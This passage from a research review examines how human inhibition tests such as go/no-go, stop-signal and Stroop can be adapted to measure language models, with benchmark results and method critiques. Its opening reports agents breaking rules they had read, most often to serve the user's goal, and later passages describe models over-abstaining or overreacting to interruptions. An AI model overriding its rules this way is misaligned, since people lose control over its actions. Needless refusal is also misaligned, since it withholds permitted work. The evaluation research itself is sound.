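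Models break such rules in other settings. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined 1,016 cases in which an agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps, broke a rule contained in a document. In 99.1 percent of them, the relevant section had appeared in the agent's input. The study examined a smaller sample more closely, and in 87 of those 98 cases the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. These figures cover only runs with a violation, so they don't show how often violations occur.

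Not all of these violations are failures of inhibition either. The agents' most common reason for overriding the rule was the user's goal. An agent that considers a rule and decides that the goal matters more has made a bad decision, whereas a false alarm in a go/no-go task is a habitual response that the person did not mean to make. A tester can tell the two apart more easily when the forbidden call brings no benefit and is likely only because the model has made it many times before.

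### Declining to answer for other reasons

Many abstention tests measure whether a model recognizes that it can't answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) uses questions that have no answer or can't be answered directly, and counts replies such as "I don't know" as correct. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), silence means printing "no answer" when a text doesn't contain the information. A model can fail these tests by overestimating what it knows. In a go/no-go test, it should have an answer ready and withhold it because a rule requires it. Nama and colleagues make the same distinction for conversations, where an assistant may know something useful but still need to stay quiet.

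Other tests require a model to judge that it shouldn't act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks, each with one task that called for action and one that didn't. On average, the models were correct on 80.6 percent of the tasks that called for action and 59.1 percent of those that didn't. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked agents to fix bugs that did not exist. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 61.5 percent of cases with low reasoning effort and 65.8 percent with the highest, a difference too small to be reliable. Changing the prompt had a larger effect. This is almost the opposite of a no-go rule, because the instruction calls for action and the model has to notice that the instruction is mistaken.

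These tests can still reveal a tendency to respond. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, studied six small models that often called a tool when they should have asked for missing details, such as the name of a song. They measured how active the internal features associated with calling and not calling were, and fitted this equation:

P(call) = σ(βm + β₀)

Here m is the activity of the calling features minus that of the others, and σ converts the result into a probability. β₀ was positive in all six models, so they were more likely than not to call the tool even when m = 0. This offset resembles a negative c. When Shi and colleagues canceled it by changing the models' activations, accuracy on cases that required no call rose by 4 to 17 percentage points in five of the six models, with little loss on the other cases.

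Prompts that merely discourage tool calls can suppress necessary calls along with unnecessary ones, as Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. On a test with only no-go trials, the drop in calls would have looked like an improvement.

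## Stop-signal tests: canceling an answer already under way

In the stop-signal task, the stop signal comes after the cue to respond, when the response may already be under way. To recreate this for a language model, a tester needs an answer that takes a while to produce and a stop signal that reaches the model while it is still answering.

### The race between going and stopping

In *Testing three models of cognitive stress effects* (2026), people classified digits as odd or even, but on a quarter of trials a red circle around the digit meant they should not respond. The delay between the digit and the circle rose after each successful stop and fell after each failure, as in Hedge and colleagues' version. A longer delay makes stopping harder, so the delay settles near the value at which the person fails half the time.

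The independent race model, which Logan and Cowan published in 1984, explains why the delay matters. The digit starts a go process, the circle starts a stop process, and the person responds only if the go process finishes first.

Suppose the stop process takes 230 milliseconds and the circle appears 250 milliseconds after the digit. The stop process then finishes 480 milliseconds after the digit appeared. The person still makes any response that would have taken less than 480 milliseconds, and the stop process cancels the rest. If 45 percent of the person's ordinary go responses take less than 480 milliseconds, the person will fail to stop on 45 percent of stop trials with this delay.

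Researchers run this reasoning backward to estimate the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT), because they can observe everything except the duration of the stop process. The integration method uses the formula

SSRT = Q(p) − mean stop-signal delay

where p is the share of stop trials on which the person responded, and Q(p) is the response time that separates the fastest share p of go trials from the rest. Verbruggen and colleagues give the example of 200 go trials and a p of .45, which makes Q(p) the 90th fastest go response. If that response took 480 milliseconds and the mean delay was 250 (both invented numbers), the SSRT is 230 milliseconds. Go trials without a response count as if they had taken the maximum time.

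A simpler method subtracts the mean delay from the mean go response time. If the mean go response time were 520 milliseconds, this method would give 270 milliseconds instead of 230. A few very slow go responses can raise the mean this much, which is why Verbruggen and colleagues prefer the integration method.

Both methods assume that a stop signal leaves the go process unchanged until the stop process finishes. Without this assumption, researchers couldn't use go trials to estimate how long the go process would have taken on stop trials. The model also assumes that the durations of the two processes are unrelated.

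### When the estimate is valid

Verbruggen and colleagues recommend keeping stop signals rare, varying their delay so that people can't predict them, telling people not to wait for them, and showing people their average response time after each block. A language model might also wait, in effect, by writing an introduction or more reasoning before its answer. A tester can check for this by comparing go trials from the test with go trials whose prompt never mentions stopping.

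The guide recommends at least 50 stop trials per person for comparing groups, but warns that this may be too few for estimates about individuals. Ranking models requires an estimate for each model, so it may also take more than 50 trials per model. These trials have to differ, because repeating the same trial at temperature zero adds little information.

Researchers should also check the race assumption for each person. Only go responses fast enough to finish before the stop process are made on stop trials, so responses on failed stop trials should be faster on average than responses on go trials. If they are slower, the guide advises against estimating an SSRT.

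It gives the same advice when someone responds on fewer than 25 percent or more than 75 percent of stop trials. If someone always stops, we learn only that the stop process finished before their fastest go response. The estimate is most reliable when they respond on about 50 percent of stop trials, because the stop process then finishes near the median go time.

People sometimes respond even when the stop signal appears together with the cue to respond. This suggests that the stop process never started, a failure psychologists call a trigger failure. The integration method counts trigger failures as slow stopping, so it overestimates the SSRT. Researchers can detect trigger failures by adding trials with no delay and analyzing them separately. These failures are an especially important source of error for language models, which can ignore a signal but have no obvious way of acting on it too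 late.

### A stop signal in the prompt

A tester can deliver the stop signal to a model in three places, and each one breaks the race model differently.

| Where the signal arrives | Go process | Stop process | Delay | Race assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | Writing the answer | Applying the stop rule | None | The go process starts first |
| After k generated tokens | Continuing the answer | Ending the turn instead of continuing | k tokens | The go process keeps running while the stop process works |
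| In live audio, while the model speaks | Producing speech | Detecting the signal and falling silent | Time since the speech began | The two processes run independently toward a single response |

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a text version of the stop-signal task, simulating 39 participants to match the 39 adults in the human experiment they modeled it on. In that experiment, each adult completed 96 go trials and 32 stop trials, with an adjustable delay before the stop signal. GPT-4o made no errors. It received the trials as text messages, so it had presumably read each stop signal before it began to reply. If so, this was a go/no-go task in which the text only described the delay.

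If the adjustable delay starts at 250 milliseconds and grows by 50 after every successful stop, a participant who never fails will face a delay of 1,800 milliseconds on the 32nd stop trial. A person who normally responds within half a second would have pressed the key long before that signal. A model that still "stops" at that delay has followed a rule about the word "stop" without canceling a response already under way.

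GPT-4o's response rate of zero also makes it impossible to calculate an SSRT. Zhang and colleagues found higher perplexity on successful stop trials than on successful go trials, a fairly large difference (0.88 standard deviations). But the two kinds of trial probably required different replies, which could explain the difference, as in their go/no-go task. They found no correlation between GPT-4o's probability measures and human brain activity during stopping, although they found some correlations for a memory task and a task-switching task.

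### A signal inserted into the answer

With an open model, a tester can pause generation after k tokens, add a stop signal to the text and let the model continue. The delay between the start of the answer and the signal is then k tokens.

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, used this technique on models reasoning about math and programming problems. They first let each model write its full reasoning, then cut the text at points between 10 and 90 percent of its length, inserted an interruption and had the model continue from there. They could not test commercial models this way, because the companies' interfaces do not let outsiders insert text into a model's reasoning.

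In one kind of interruption, the software closed the reasoning section, so the model had to start its final answer. The models often kept reasoning inside the answer. After early interruptions on hard problems, answers were sometimes up to ten times longer than usual. In programming tasks, the reasoning often continued in code comments. On math problems, the small Qwen3-1.7B sometimes gave its answer and then wrote out the reasoning instead of ending its turn.

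A stop-signal test that checked only whether the reasoning section had ended would count all of these as successes. The tester therefore has to define which activity should stop and check for it in the rest of the output. But the longer answers are not clearly failures of inhibition, because the model had to provide an answer and may have needed more reasoning to find one on a hard problem.

A second kind of interruption asked the model to answer faster but left the reasoning section open. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B generally wrote less afterward, while Magistral-Small-1.2 hardly changed. On hard problems, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B sometimes overreacted by ending their reasoning almost immediately, though the request was only to hurry, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percent. A test that contains only stop signals can't detect this overreaction, so a model that stops at any interruption would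 score well. Some human versions of the task avoid this by mixing stop signals with signals that people have to ignore.

The third kind corrected a detail of the problem, for example by changing the allowed range of a score. The models' prompts had included a warning that such updates might arrive, but their reasoning sometimes included doubts about whether the correction was real and went back to the original version. Wu and colleagues then added a sentence, written as if by the model, attributing the update to the user. This restored accuracy on the two easier sets of math problems. These errors resemble trigger failures, because the signal was in the text but the model did not treat it as an instruction.

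Performance generally got worse as the corrections came later. This looks like the human pattern, in which longer delays before the stop signal make stopping harder, but a late correction also leaves the model with more finished work to revise. A test of stopping needs a response that requires no problem-solving, so that a later signal doesn't create extra work.

The location of the signal also matters. Wu and colleagues usually inserted it into the model's own text. Models did slightly worse when the correction came in a new user message than when it appeared in their own text with an explanatory sentence. A new message is also a problem for a stop-signal test because it normally ends the model's turn. The software has then already canceled the answer, so the test only shows whether the model resumes it.

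### An example with invented numbers

A one-word answer is too short for a token-delay test because it ends after one or two tokens. Copying a list takes longer and is still easy. The prompt could contain two lists of 20 common words and name a shape. The model would copy the first list if the shape is a square and the second if it is a circle, but it must end its reply immediately if the word STOP appears. Each trial would use new lists.

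The software lets the model copy some of the words, inserts STOP and records whether the model ends its turn or writes another word. In one control condition, it inserts nothing. In another, it inserts NOTE, a word that the rule doesn't mention. The numbers below are invented and assume 200 trials for each percentage:

| Words copied before the signal | Continued with no signal | Continued after NOTE | Continued after STOP |
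|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99% | 2% |
| 2 | 100% | 98% | 5% |
| 5 | 100% | 98% | 12% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 30% |
| 15 | 100% | 97% | 46% |
| 19 | 100% | 96% | 55% |

The first control shows that copying is prepotent, since the model always continues if nothing interrupts it. The second shows that an unexpected word in capital letters is not enough to stop it. Together they support the conclusion that the model responds to the meaning of STOP, and that STOP becomes less effective later in the list. The increase from 12 to 30 percent is too large to plausibly be chance, but the increase from 46 to 55 percent could be, so the test doesn't show whether the curve is still rising at the end.

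People also fail more often after longer delays, but the race model's explanation can't apply to the language model. A person fails after a long delay because the go process has almost finished and the stop process has too little time to catch up. The software pauses the language model's copying, and the model takes in the whole signal before it produces another word, so a longer delay doesn't leave it less opportunity to process the signal.

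The curve could rise for several other reasons. A longer run of copied words may strengthen the tendency to copy the next one, much as a run of go trials can. The rule about STOP is also farther back in the text, and the model may be more likely to finish a list that is nearly done. Lists of 40 words would help separate these explanations. If the model continues equally often after 15 words of a 20-word list and 15 words of a 40-word list, the number of words already copied matters more than the number left. To test the effect of distance, the tester can place unrelated text between the rule and the lists.

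A tester with access to the model's probabilities can also measure the difference in log-probability between ending the turn and writing the next word. This would let the tester detect a growing tendency to continue, even in a model that stops on every trial.

### Why a token count is not an SSRT

The example contains everything the integration method requires, so someone could calculate an "SSRT" from it. The average delay is 8.5 words, and the model continues after STOP on 25 percent of trials, which is just within the guide's limits. Every uninterrupted reply is 20 words long, so Q(p) is 20 for any response rate. The "SSRT" is therefore 20 − 8.5 = 11.5 words.

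This result is meaningless because whenever the model stopped, it did so without writing another word. The 11.5 words come from subtracting the average delay from the length of the list, so a 40-word list with the same delays and response rate would give 31.5.

The example may be unfair because all the replies have the same length, whereas human response times vary. Reasoning models allow a better test of the method. Suppose a model reasons for a varying number of tokens before giving a one-word answer, and the stop signal arrives after 300 tokens. Suppose also that the model answers within 300 tokens on 60 of 200 go trials, or 30 percent.

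If the model stops at every signal it receives, it will still answer on 30 percent of stop trials, because on those it finishes before the signal arrives. Q(p) is then the 60th shortest reasoning length, which is 300 tokens, and subtracting the 300-token signal delay gives an SSRT of 0. If the model instead fails to stop at a fifth of the signals it receives, its response rate rises by 14 points to 44 percent, and Q(p) becomes the 88th shortest length. If that length is 340 tokens, the SSRT is 40 tokens.

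The second model stops immediately or not at all, so the 40 tokens do not mean that it is slower to stop. They reflect how often it ignored the signal and how much its reasoning lengths vary. The share of delivered signals that the model ignores is a more informative score for a test like this. That share should exclude trials on which the model finished before the signal, although a human SSRT analysis would include them.

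A model could also take several tokens to stop, for example by completing a sentence first. The tester can then count the tokens written after the signal. Psychologists need the race model because a successful stop leaves them nothing to time, whereas a language model's text shows where it stopped. The count should be reported in words or tokens, not milliseconds, because the time per token depends on the hardware. Words are better for comparing models, since different models divide the same text into different tokens.

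*A computational model of inhibitory control in frontal cortex and basal ganglia* (Wiecki and Frank, 2013) simulates groups of brain cells whose activity builds up over time and triggers a response when it crosses a threshold. With an added region for stopping, the simulation reproduces key human and animal findings from the stop-signal task. The stop signal can arrive while activity is still building up, but a language model that receives its signal between tokens has no corresponding interval.

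Wiecki and Frank also distinguish stopping a response from replacing it with another. Having the model write CANCELED after the signal tests replacement. Having it end its turn is closer to the human task, provided the tester has confirmed that the model can end its turn partway through a list when simply asked to.

### Speech models that listen while they talk

Full-duplex speech models process incoming sound while they speak. An interruption can therefore arrive mid-answer without the software pausing the model, which makes this setup the closest to the human task.

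*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) measured stop latency, the time from the start of the user's speech to the moment the model falls silent. OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime stopped an average of 0.23 seconds after a real interruption began. This looks similar to human performance. *A Bayesian Mixture Modelling of Stop Signal Reaction Time Distributions* (Soltanifar, Escobar and colleagues, 2020) reports that young adults have a stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) of about 0.2 seconds when they stop a continuous action such as typing.

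But GPT-4o Realtime stopped just as quickly for speech it should have talked through. Its stop latency was 0.21 seconds when the user said something like "uh-huh" and 0.18 seconds when the user spoke to someone else or a stranger talked in the background. A detector that cuts off the audio whenever it picks up a voice would produce the same pattern, so the short latency doesn't show that the model recognized a reason to stop. OpenAI has since released newer speech models, but any test that measures only how quickly a model stops has the same problem.

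Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *DuplexAct*, tested ten models, most of them newer, both on stopping for an interruption and on continuing through speech that did not call for a stop. Every model stopped on at least 94.7 percent of interruptions, and the four commercial models stopped on all of them. They did much worse at continuing:

| Model | Stopped when interrupted | Time to stop (seconds) | Continued when it should |
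|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 98.0% | 0.96 | 46.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 100% | 1.61 | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 100% | 1.74 | 70.0% |
| Grok Voice | 100% | 2.37 | 67.8% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 95.1% | 5.20 | 91.9% |

Across the ten models, those that took longer to stop were generally better at continuing when they should (rank correlation 0.84). This suggests that the models differ largely in how readily they fall silent, and less in how well they recognize which speech requires them to stop. Ranking them by stopping time alone would put Moshi first, even though it fell silent on more than half of the occasions when it should have continued.

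Dong and colleagues also set no deadline for stopping, which makes the high success rates less convincing. A model passed if its turn ended at any time before the recording did, even if it ignored the interruption and finished its answer five seconds later. Raon-SpeechChat's slow stops and strong record of continuing are consistent with ignoring the interruption, but they don't prove it. A tester can check by playing the same conversation without the interruption and measuring how long the model's turn normally lasts.

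*MTR-DuplexBench* (2025) deals with both problems. It requires the model to stop within two seconds. It places the interruption between a quarter and half of the way through a response whose full length is already known, so the model would have kept speaking if nobody had interrupted it. The overall score also requires a proper reply after the interruption, so a tester interested in stopping should report the stopping result separately.

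The delay needs similar control. In Dong and colleagues' test, another language model decided once per second whether to interrupt, so the delay varied with what the tested model was saying. *EchoChain* (2026) times interruptions from the moment the model starts to speak, as a stop-signal delay would require. It tests whether models take new information into account, but a tester could use the same timing method to compare stopping after, say, one, three and five seconds of speech.

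Even with a controlled delay, stopping a long spoken answer differs from canceling a key press. A key press either happens or doesn't, whereas a speaker can stop at any point, and the tester can time the stop directly. The race model would fit better if the language model had to say a single word. The tester could play a high or low tone, and the language model would say "left" or "right" as quickly as possible, but stay silent if a beep followed. The go response time would be the time from the tone to the start of the word, and the tester could adjust the delay before the beep until the language model fails on half of the stop trials.

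This design would provide all the data needed for an SSRT, including the response times on failed stop trials that the race check requires. But the independence assumption would remain doubtful, because in many of these systems the same network produces the speech and decides whether to continue. A beep could slow the word even when it fails to stop it from being spoken. Responses on failed stop trials might then be slower than ordinary go responses, in which case the guide's rule would not allow an SSRT to be estimated.

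If the data did pass the check, the estimate would still cover the whole system, including network delay and any speech already queued for playback. Human SSRTs include similar delays, since a person has to perceive the signal, and the preprint *Non-decision time* challenges the traditional view of SSRT as mainly a measure of inhibitory control. For a speech model, the tester can measure part of the delay by having the software cut the audio automatically at the beep. If that alone takes 150 milliseconds and the SSRT is 200, at most 50 milliseconds can come from the model.

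## Ruling out other causes of failure

A model that answers "red" when the word RED appears in blue may have failed to withhold the word. Or it may have misunderstood the task, misread the input or lost track of the rule partway through the session. The wrong answer is the same in each case, so a tester needs extra trials where these causes would produce different results.

### Misunderstanding the task

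In the n-back task, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. Gong, Wan and Wang gave this task to GPT-3.5. It did poorly when n was 2 or 3, and they concluded that the model had a memory limit similar to a person's. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) tested whether models were performing the right task. They had each of eight models write out the letters it was comparing, as in "a and k are different".

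All eight models were perfect on the 1-back task. On the 2-back task, four named the correct letter at most 15 percent of the time. The weakest, Qwen 1.5 14B, nearly always named the letter one place back, so it was doing the 1-back task. Hu and Lewis then compared the probabilities the models assigned to answers that fit each version of the task. Qwen assigned higher probability to the 1-back answers even after a full demonstration of the 2-back task, whereas Llama 3.1 70B assigned higher probability to the correct answers when given only the instructions. Qwen also failed a practice session with feedback, in which it had ten attempts to get two short examples right in a row.

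This misunderstanding was easy to identify because it led to a distinctive wrong letter. Misunderstandings are harder to detect in the Stroop task, because a model that misinterprets the task as reading the word gives the same answer as one that fails to withhold the word. A tester can check for this by asking about the rule, for example whether the answer should come from the line marked "Word" or the line marked "Ink". A model that chooses "Word" has misunderstood the rule, while one that chooses "Ink" but still answers with the word "red" can state the rule but does not apply it.

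Asking this in a separate conversation is safer because practice can change the performance it is meant to check. When Hu and Lewis replaced the demonstration with interactive practice, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the 3-back task fell from 93 to 62 percent.

A model may also understand the rule but have trouble with the form of the answer. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested the same abilities with easier and harder methods in 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For example, a harder method required the model to write an answer freely, while an easier one only required it to give the correct option a higher probability than the alternatives. The harder methods generally produced lower scores, and the gap was reliably larger for smaller models in three of the four abilities tested.

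The exception was the ability closest to inhibition, which was tested with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat seems to cost $3 but costs $1.50. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, because they strongly preferred the tempting answer. The small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but they gave much more probability to unusual answers that were neither.

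Comparing only the correct and prepotent answers can therefore make a weak model look good at inhibition. A tester should run both formats and record how much probability the model gives to other answers. If the model succeeds only when the options are compared, it may have trouble producing the answer. If it gives most of its probability to unrelated answers, it probably never had a strong response to withhold.

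### Performance gates

A performance gate is a minimum score that a model must reach for its interference to count. Hou and colleagues required models to score reliably above chance on congruent Stroop trials, and 51 of their 54 models passed. The gate made little difference to the result. Interference exceeded the human figure by 32.0 points across all 54 models and by 34.8 points across the 51 that passed.

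The flaw is that the printed word is the correct answer on a congruent trial, so a model can pass by reading it. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their gates do not establish comprehension. A neutral trial such as SHIP in blue is better, because reading the word gives a wrong answer. The table shows the expected accuracy of four imaginary models in a typed task with four colors:

| What the model does | Congruent | Neutral | Incongruent | Passes congruent gate | Passes neutral gate |
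|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reads the word | 100% | 0% | 0% | Yes | No |
| Guesses a color | 25% | 25% | 25% | No | No |
| Picks any color name in the prompt | 100% | 100% | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Names the ink, but sometimes slips when the word conflicts | 100% | 98% | 60% | Yes | Yes |

The third model passes the neutral gate because "blue" is the only color name in the prompt. On incongruent trials, it picks one of two color names at random, so all its errors look like intrusions. To detect this, the tester can add a line such as "Border: green" to the neutral trials. A model that picks a color name at random will answer "green" about half the time, while one that follows the rule will still answer "blue".

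The pass mark should also be well above chance. In a task with three colors and 100 trials, a model can score reliably above chance with 42 correct answers and still get most trials wrong. In the n-back task, 19 of the 32 models that passed Hou and colleagues' gate had a balanced accuracy below 60 percent, where guessing gives 50. A pass mark of about 95 percent on neutral trials would make other causes of error unlikely, but it would exclude more models, and the tester should report which ones.

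The gate should also use different trials from the interference score. Otherwise, a model that is lucky on congruent trials is more likely to pass and will also show a larger drop on incongruent ones. Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis with separate trials and found similar gaps, so luck does not explain their results.

### Misreading the input or losing the rule

To check whether a model has read a typed trial correctly, a tester can ask it to copy the two entries or name the middle letter of a string. If it can't, its errors on that format provide little evidence about inhibition. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) concede in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, an earlier version of the flanker study with letters, that their models may have had trouble with the idea of the center. Asking a model to copy the string would not test for this problem, because it can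 copy every letter without working out which is in the middle. For images, a tester can use colored Xs to check whether the model recognizes the colors and words in black to check whether it can read them.

A model can also start by following the right rule and later stop. In Hu and Lewis's study, Gemma 2 27B started the 2-back task correctly, but about halfway through the 24 letters, its answers fit the 1-back task more often. To test whether earlier errors caused this drift, they wrote 1-back answers into the model's history. The more of these answers the history contained, the more often the model continued with the 1-back task. Correct answers in the history did not affect later answers as strongly.

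A long Stroop session could go wrong in the same way. If a model reads a word instead of naming its color, the error stays in its input and may make another error more likely. A single early mistake could therefore cause a low score at the end of the session. The tester can run the same trial in three conditions: after the model's own answers, after a history in which every answer is correct, and in a new conversation. If accuracy recovers in the second condition, the earlier errors were the problem. If it recovers only in the third, the length of the session probably matters.

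Another control is to repeat the rule just before the trial. A model that has lost the rule should then improve on late neutral trials as well as incongruent ones. Improvement on incongruent trials alone is harder to interpret, because a reminder to ignore the word may help a model withhold a response even if it never lost the rule.

### Changing the wording

A failure may also be specific to one prompt. In their 2025 version of the study, de Langis and colleagues combined three paraphrases of the instructions with ten formats, which differed in punctuation, spacing and capital letters. This gave 30 prompts for each of 32 flanker strings, or 960 trials per model. Because every paraphrase appears in every format, a tester can see whether errors depend on the wording or the layout. But there are only three wordings, so the design estimates the effect of layout much better than the effect of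 wording.

Average accuracy can hide the effect of paraphrasing. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, asked 13 models factual and mathematical questions in several equivalent wordings, with random sampling turned off. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than about 5 points, but for up to 23 percent of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across wordings. On one set of factual questions, GPT-3.5's grade changed for 16 percent of the questions, but its accuracy changed by only 0.5 points because gains and losses canceled out.

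Some of these changes may come from faulty paraphrases, since human annotators agreed that the questions asked the same thing in only 92 to 98 percent of the pairs they checked. The study didn't test inhibition, but it shows why one wrong answer to one prompt is weak evidence that a model can't withhold a particular response.

Faghih and colleagues also report how often a model is right on at least one wording and how often it is right on all of them. They treat the first figure as an upper limit on the model's knowledge, which makes sense for open questions. But in a flanker test with two answers, a model that answers at random, independently for each of ten wordings, has a 99.9 percent chance of being right at least once. Calculating interference separately for each wording is more useful for such tests. If the interference is large in one wording and absent in the others, the prompt's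 wording is the likely cause.

Wang's redefined words show a more stable pattern. The average size of the interference depended heavily on the wording, but 78 to 81 percent of observations showed some interference under each of the four wordings.

### Exposure to published tasks

Language models' training data probably includes many descriptions of the Stroop task, which usually explain that the correct answer is the ink color. A model could therefore do well by recognizing the test, even if it would give the habitual answer in an unfamiliar situation. It could also reproduce the human pattern of errors. Hou and colleagues reused public trial sequences and noted that published materials may be in the models' training data, but they did not test for this.

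Hu and Frank argue that exposure was not a major concern in their study because they compared two ways of testing the same items and had no strong reason to think exposure would favor one of them. This argument is weaker for inhibition tests, because published explanations of the Stroop task are mostly about incongruent trials. Exposure could therefore help on those trials in particular and reduce the measured interference.

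Recognizing the task does not guarantee success, however. In the example from EurekAlert!, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the Stroop test and still made mistakes.

A tester can check for exposure by keeping the conflict and changing everything that identifies the task. The prompt might describe paint cans in a warehouse, with "Label: RED" and "Contents: blue", and ask for the color of the paint inside. The tester can also invent a mapping that no published test contains, following Wang's redefinition of "doctor" as "forest". Arbitrary meanings like this produced interference in 92 percent of observations, compared with 70 percent for antonyms, so the effect does not depend on a familiar test.

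An invented mapping may also be harder to apply, so it needs its own neutral trials. Suppose a model scores 99 percent on neutral trials and 97 percent on incongruent trials of the published task. If it scores 98 and 75 percent on the new version, the conflict is harder to overcome when the task is unfamiliar. If it scores 78 and 75 percent, the main difficulty is applying the mapping. The tester also has to remeasure the strength of the prepotent response, since changing the words may have weakened it.

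Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, notes that GPT-4's accuracy on a story about a character's false belief fell from 97.5 percent to zero when an object was placed on a box instead of in it. Lin takes this as evidence that the model relied on superficial cues. Altering a Stroop task could reveal the same weakness, but only if the correct answer stays clear.

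### Reasoning mode and code

Testers have to decide whether to allow reasoning and code, which can remove most Stroop and flanker errors. Dolan quotes Suketu Patel, who led the study of long Stroop lists, as saying that any strategy that avoids suppressing word reading defeats the purpose of the test, and that reasoning and code are ways of "papering over a deficiency at the signal level". People can cheat too, for example by blurring their vision so that they can't read the words, and Patel says this also invalidates the test.

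Patel does not claim that language models can't do the task. They could probably handle longer lists with more training data, but Patel thinks this would be a task-specific skill, not a general ability to control responses. On this view, the test should show what a model does when it has to answer directly.

Other researchers have excluded similar strategies to keep the comparison with people fair. De Langis and colleagues left reasoning models out of their 2025 version because the human tasks require reactions too fast for deliberate thought. Hu and Lewis had models recite the most recent letters before each n-back answer. This improved accuracy considerably, even in the weakest models, but Hu and Lewis reported the results only for comparison because people would not have time to recite the letters.

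The opposing view is that the test should cover the whole system, including its reasoning and tools, and that all that matters is whether the system follows the instruction. A user who asks for the ink color needs the right answer, however the system finds it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) partly supports this view by warning against "mechanistic chauvinism", the mistake of dismissing an ability because a model achieves it differently from a person. If inhibition means withholding a prepotent response because an instruction requires it, a model that reasons its way to "blue" meets the definition, provided "red" was likely to begin with.

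Patel's comparison with blurred vision fits doing the task with code better than doing it by reasoning. A program that measures the color of each pixel never processes the word, so it faces no conflict. TechRadar reports that GPT-5 got a perfect Stroop score using code. This shows that the model understood the instruction and chose a good tool, but not that it can withhold a word it has read. A model that reasons in text still has both the word and the color in its input, and the word can cause errors in its reasoning. Reasoning therefore doesn't remove the conflict, though it gives the model more opportunity to resolve it.

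A tester who follows Patel should turn off reasoning and tools, confirm that they stayed off, and limit the conclusion to direct answers. A tester interested in the whole system should allow both and describe the score as obedience under conflict. The report should then state how often the model used each strategy and give a separate score for each. Patel says that some models were inconsistent about using code. If a model uses code on half the trials, and is always right with it but right only 20 percent of the time without it, its average score is 60 percent, which is far from its accuracy either with or without code.

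Switching off a model's reasoning mode may not stop it from reasoning, because it can reason in its visible answer instead. Lei and colleagues compared six settings, from reasoning switched on to a reply that already began with "The answer is" and left only the answer to fill in. This last setting is the strictest, and it suits a Stroop test because the next words have to be the color. It would not suit a go/no-go test in which the correct response is an empty reply, because the reply has already begun.

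To measure the effect of reasoning, a tester has to compare the same model with reasoning on and off. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) studied a quality of replies that it calls warm restraint. Comparisons between separate reasoning and chat models suggested that reasoning greatly reduced this quality. But when the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same 11 models, none got reliably worse and three got better, so the apparent harm came from other differences between the models.

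The same problem affects some evidence on cognitive tasks. In Hou and colleagues' n-back test, only the three reasoning models passed the gate with at least 80 percent balanced accuracy. This fits the idea that reasoning helps, but those models also differ from the others in their training.

Comparing the same model with and without reasoning gives mixed results. In de Langis and colleagues' 2026 study, reasoning nearly eliminated Qwen 32B's flanker interference. But in *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B did better without reasoning when the prompt contained one worked example. For Gemma4-31B, reasoning made almost no difference on four tasks that were already easy for it. *SyntaxBench* suggests that reasoning can make the format of answers less consistent, so a tester should check whether any extra errors are only formatting mistakes.

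Reasoning could also make a model lose track of the rule. De Langis and colleagues gave models a card-sorting task in which they had to infer a rule from feedback and notice when it changed. The researchers instructed the models to keep the same rule after a correct answer, but Qwen3-8B's reasoning text included the possibility that the rule had changed even after such feedback. Some reasoning texts did not finish within 30,000 tokens. With the basic prompt, a reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 14 percent, while the ordinary version scored 31 percent, though the two also differ in training.

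Even within one model, switching reasoning on or off can change more than the amount of reasoning. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret words such as "some" and "or", compared the two modes using the same sampling settings and prompts that differed only by an empty reasoning section. It also capped reasoning at various lengths between 64 and 2,048 tokens. The capped runs share one template, so differences between them are stronger evidence about the effect of the amount of reasoning than differences between the two modes. Researchers could use the same design in a Stroop test to see whether interference shrinks steadily as the cap rises.

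### What each control leaves open

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Question about which entry to use | Not knowing the rule | Whether the model can apply it |
| Neutral trials with a high pass mark | Reading every word; not recognizing colors | Picking any color name in the prompt |
| Neutral trials with a second color | Picking any color name | Trouble specific to conflicting words |
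| Copying the input or naming the middle letter | Misreading the trial | Using the wrong part of it |
| Correct history or a new conversation | Errors caused by earlier mistakes | Misunderstanding from the start |
| Several wordings and formats | A fault in one prompt | A fault that all the prompts share |
| Renamed task with its own neutral trials | Relying on the published version | Experience with similar conflicts |
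| Direct answer without reasoning or code | Success through either strategy | How the full system would behave |

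## Reliability: ranking models by a difference score

Suppose a Stroop test includes all of these controls, and one model shows 5 points of interference while another shows 8. This is a reason to prefer the first model only if it would probably show less interference again on a repeat of the test. Reliability is how consistently a measure ranks the same people or models across repeated tests. Interference is a difference score, meaning one condition's score minus another's, and such scores often rank people inconsistently even when the effect itself is beyond doubt.

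### The reliability paradox

The Stroop effect is one of the easiest findings in psychology to reproduce. Hedge and colleagues cite a project in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments, and every attempt to reproduce the effect succeeded. An effect replicates this well when nearly everyone shows it to a similar degree. But when people differ so little, small measurement errors can change their ranking. Hedge and colleagues call this the reliability paradox.

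They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

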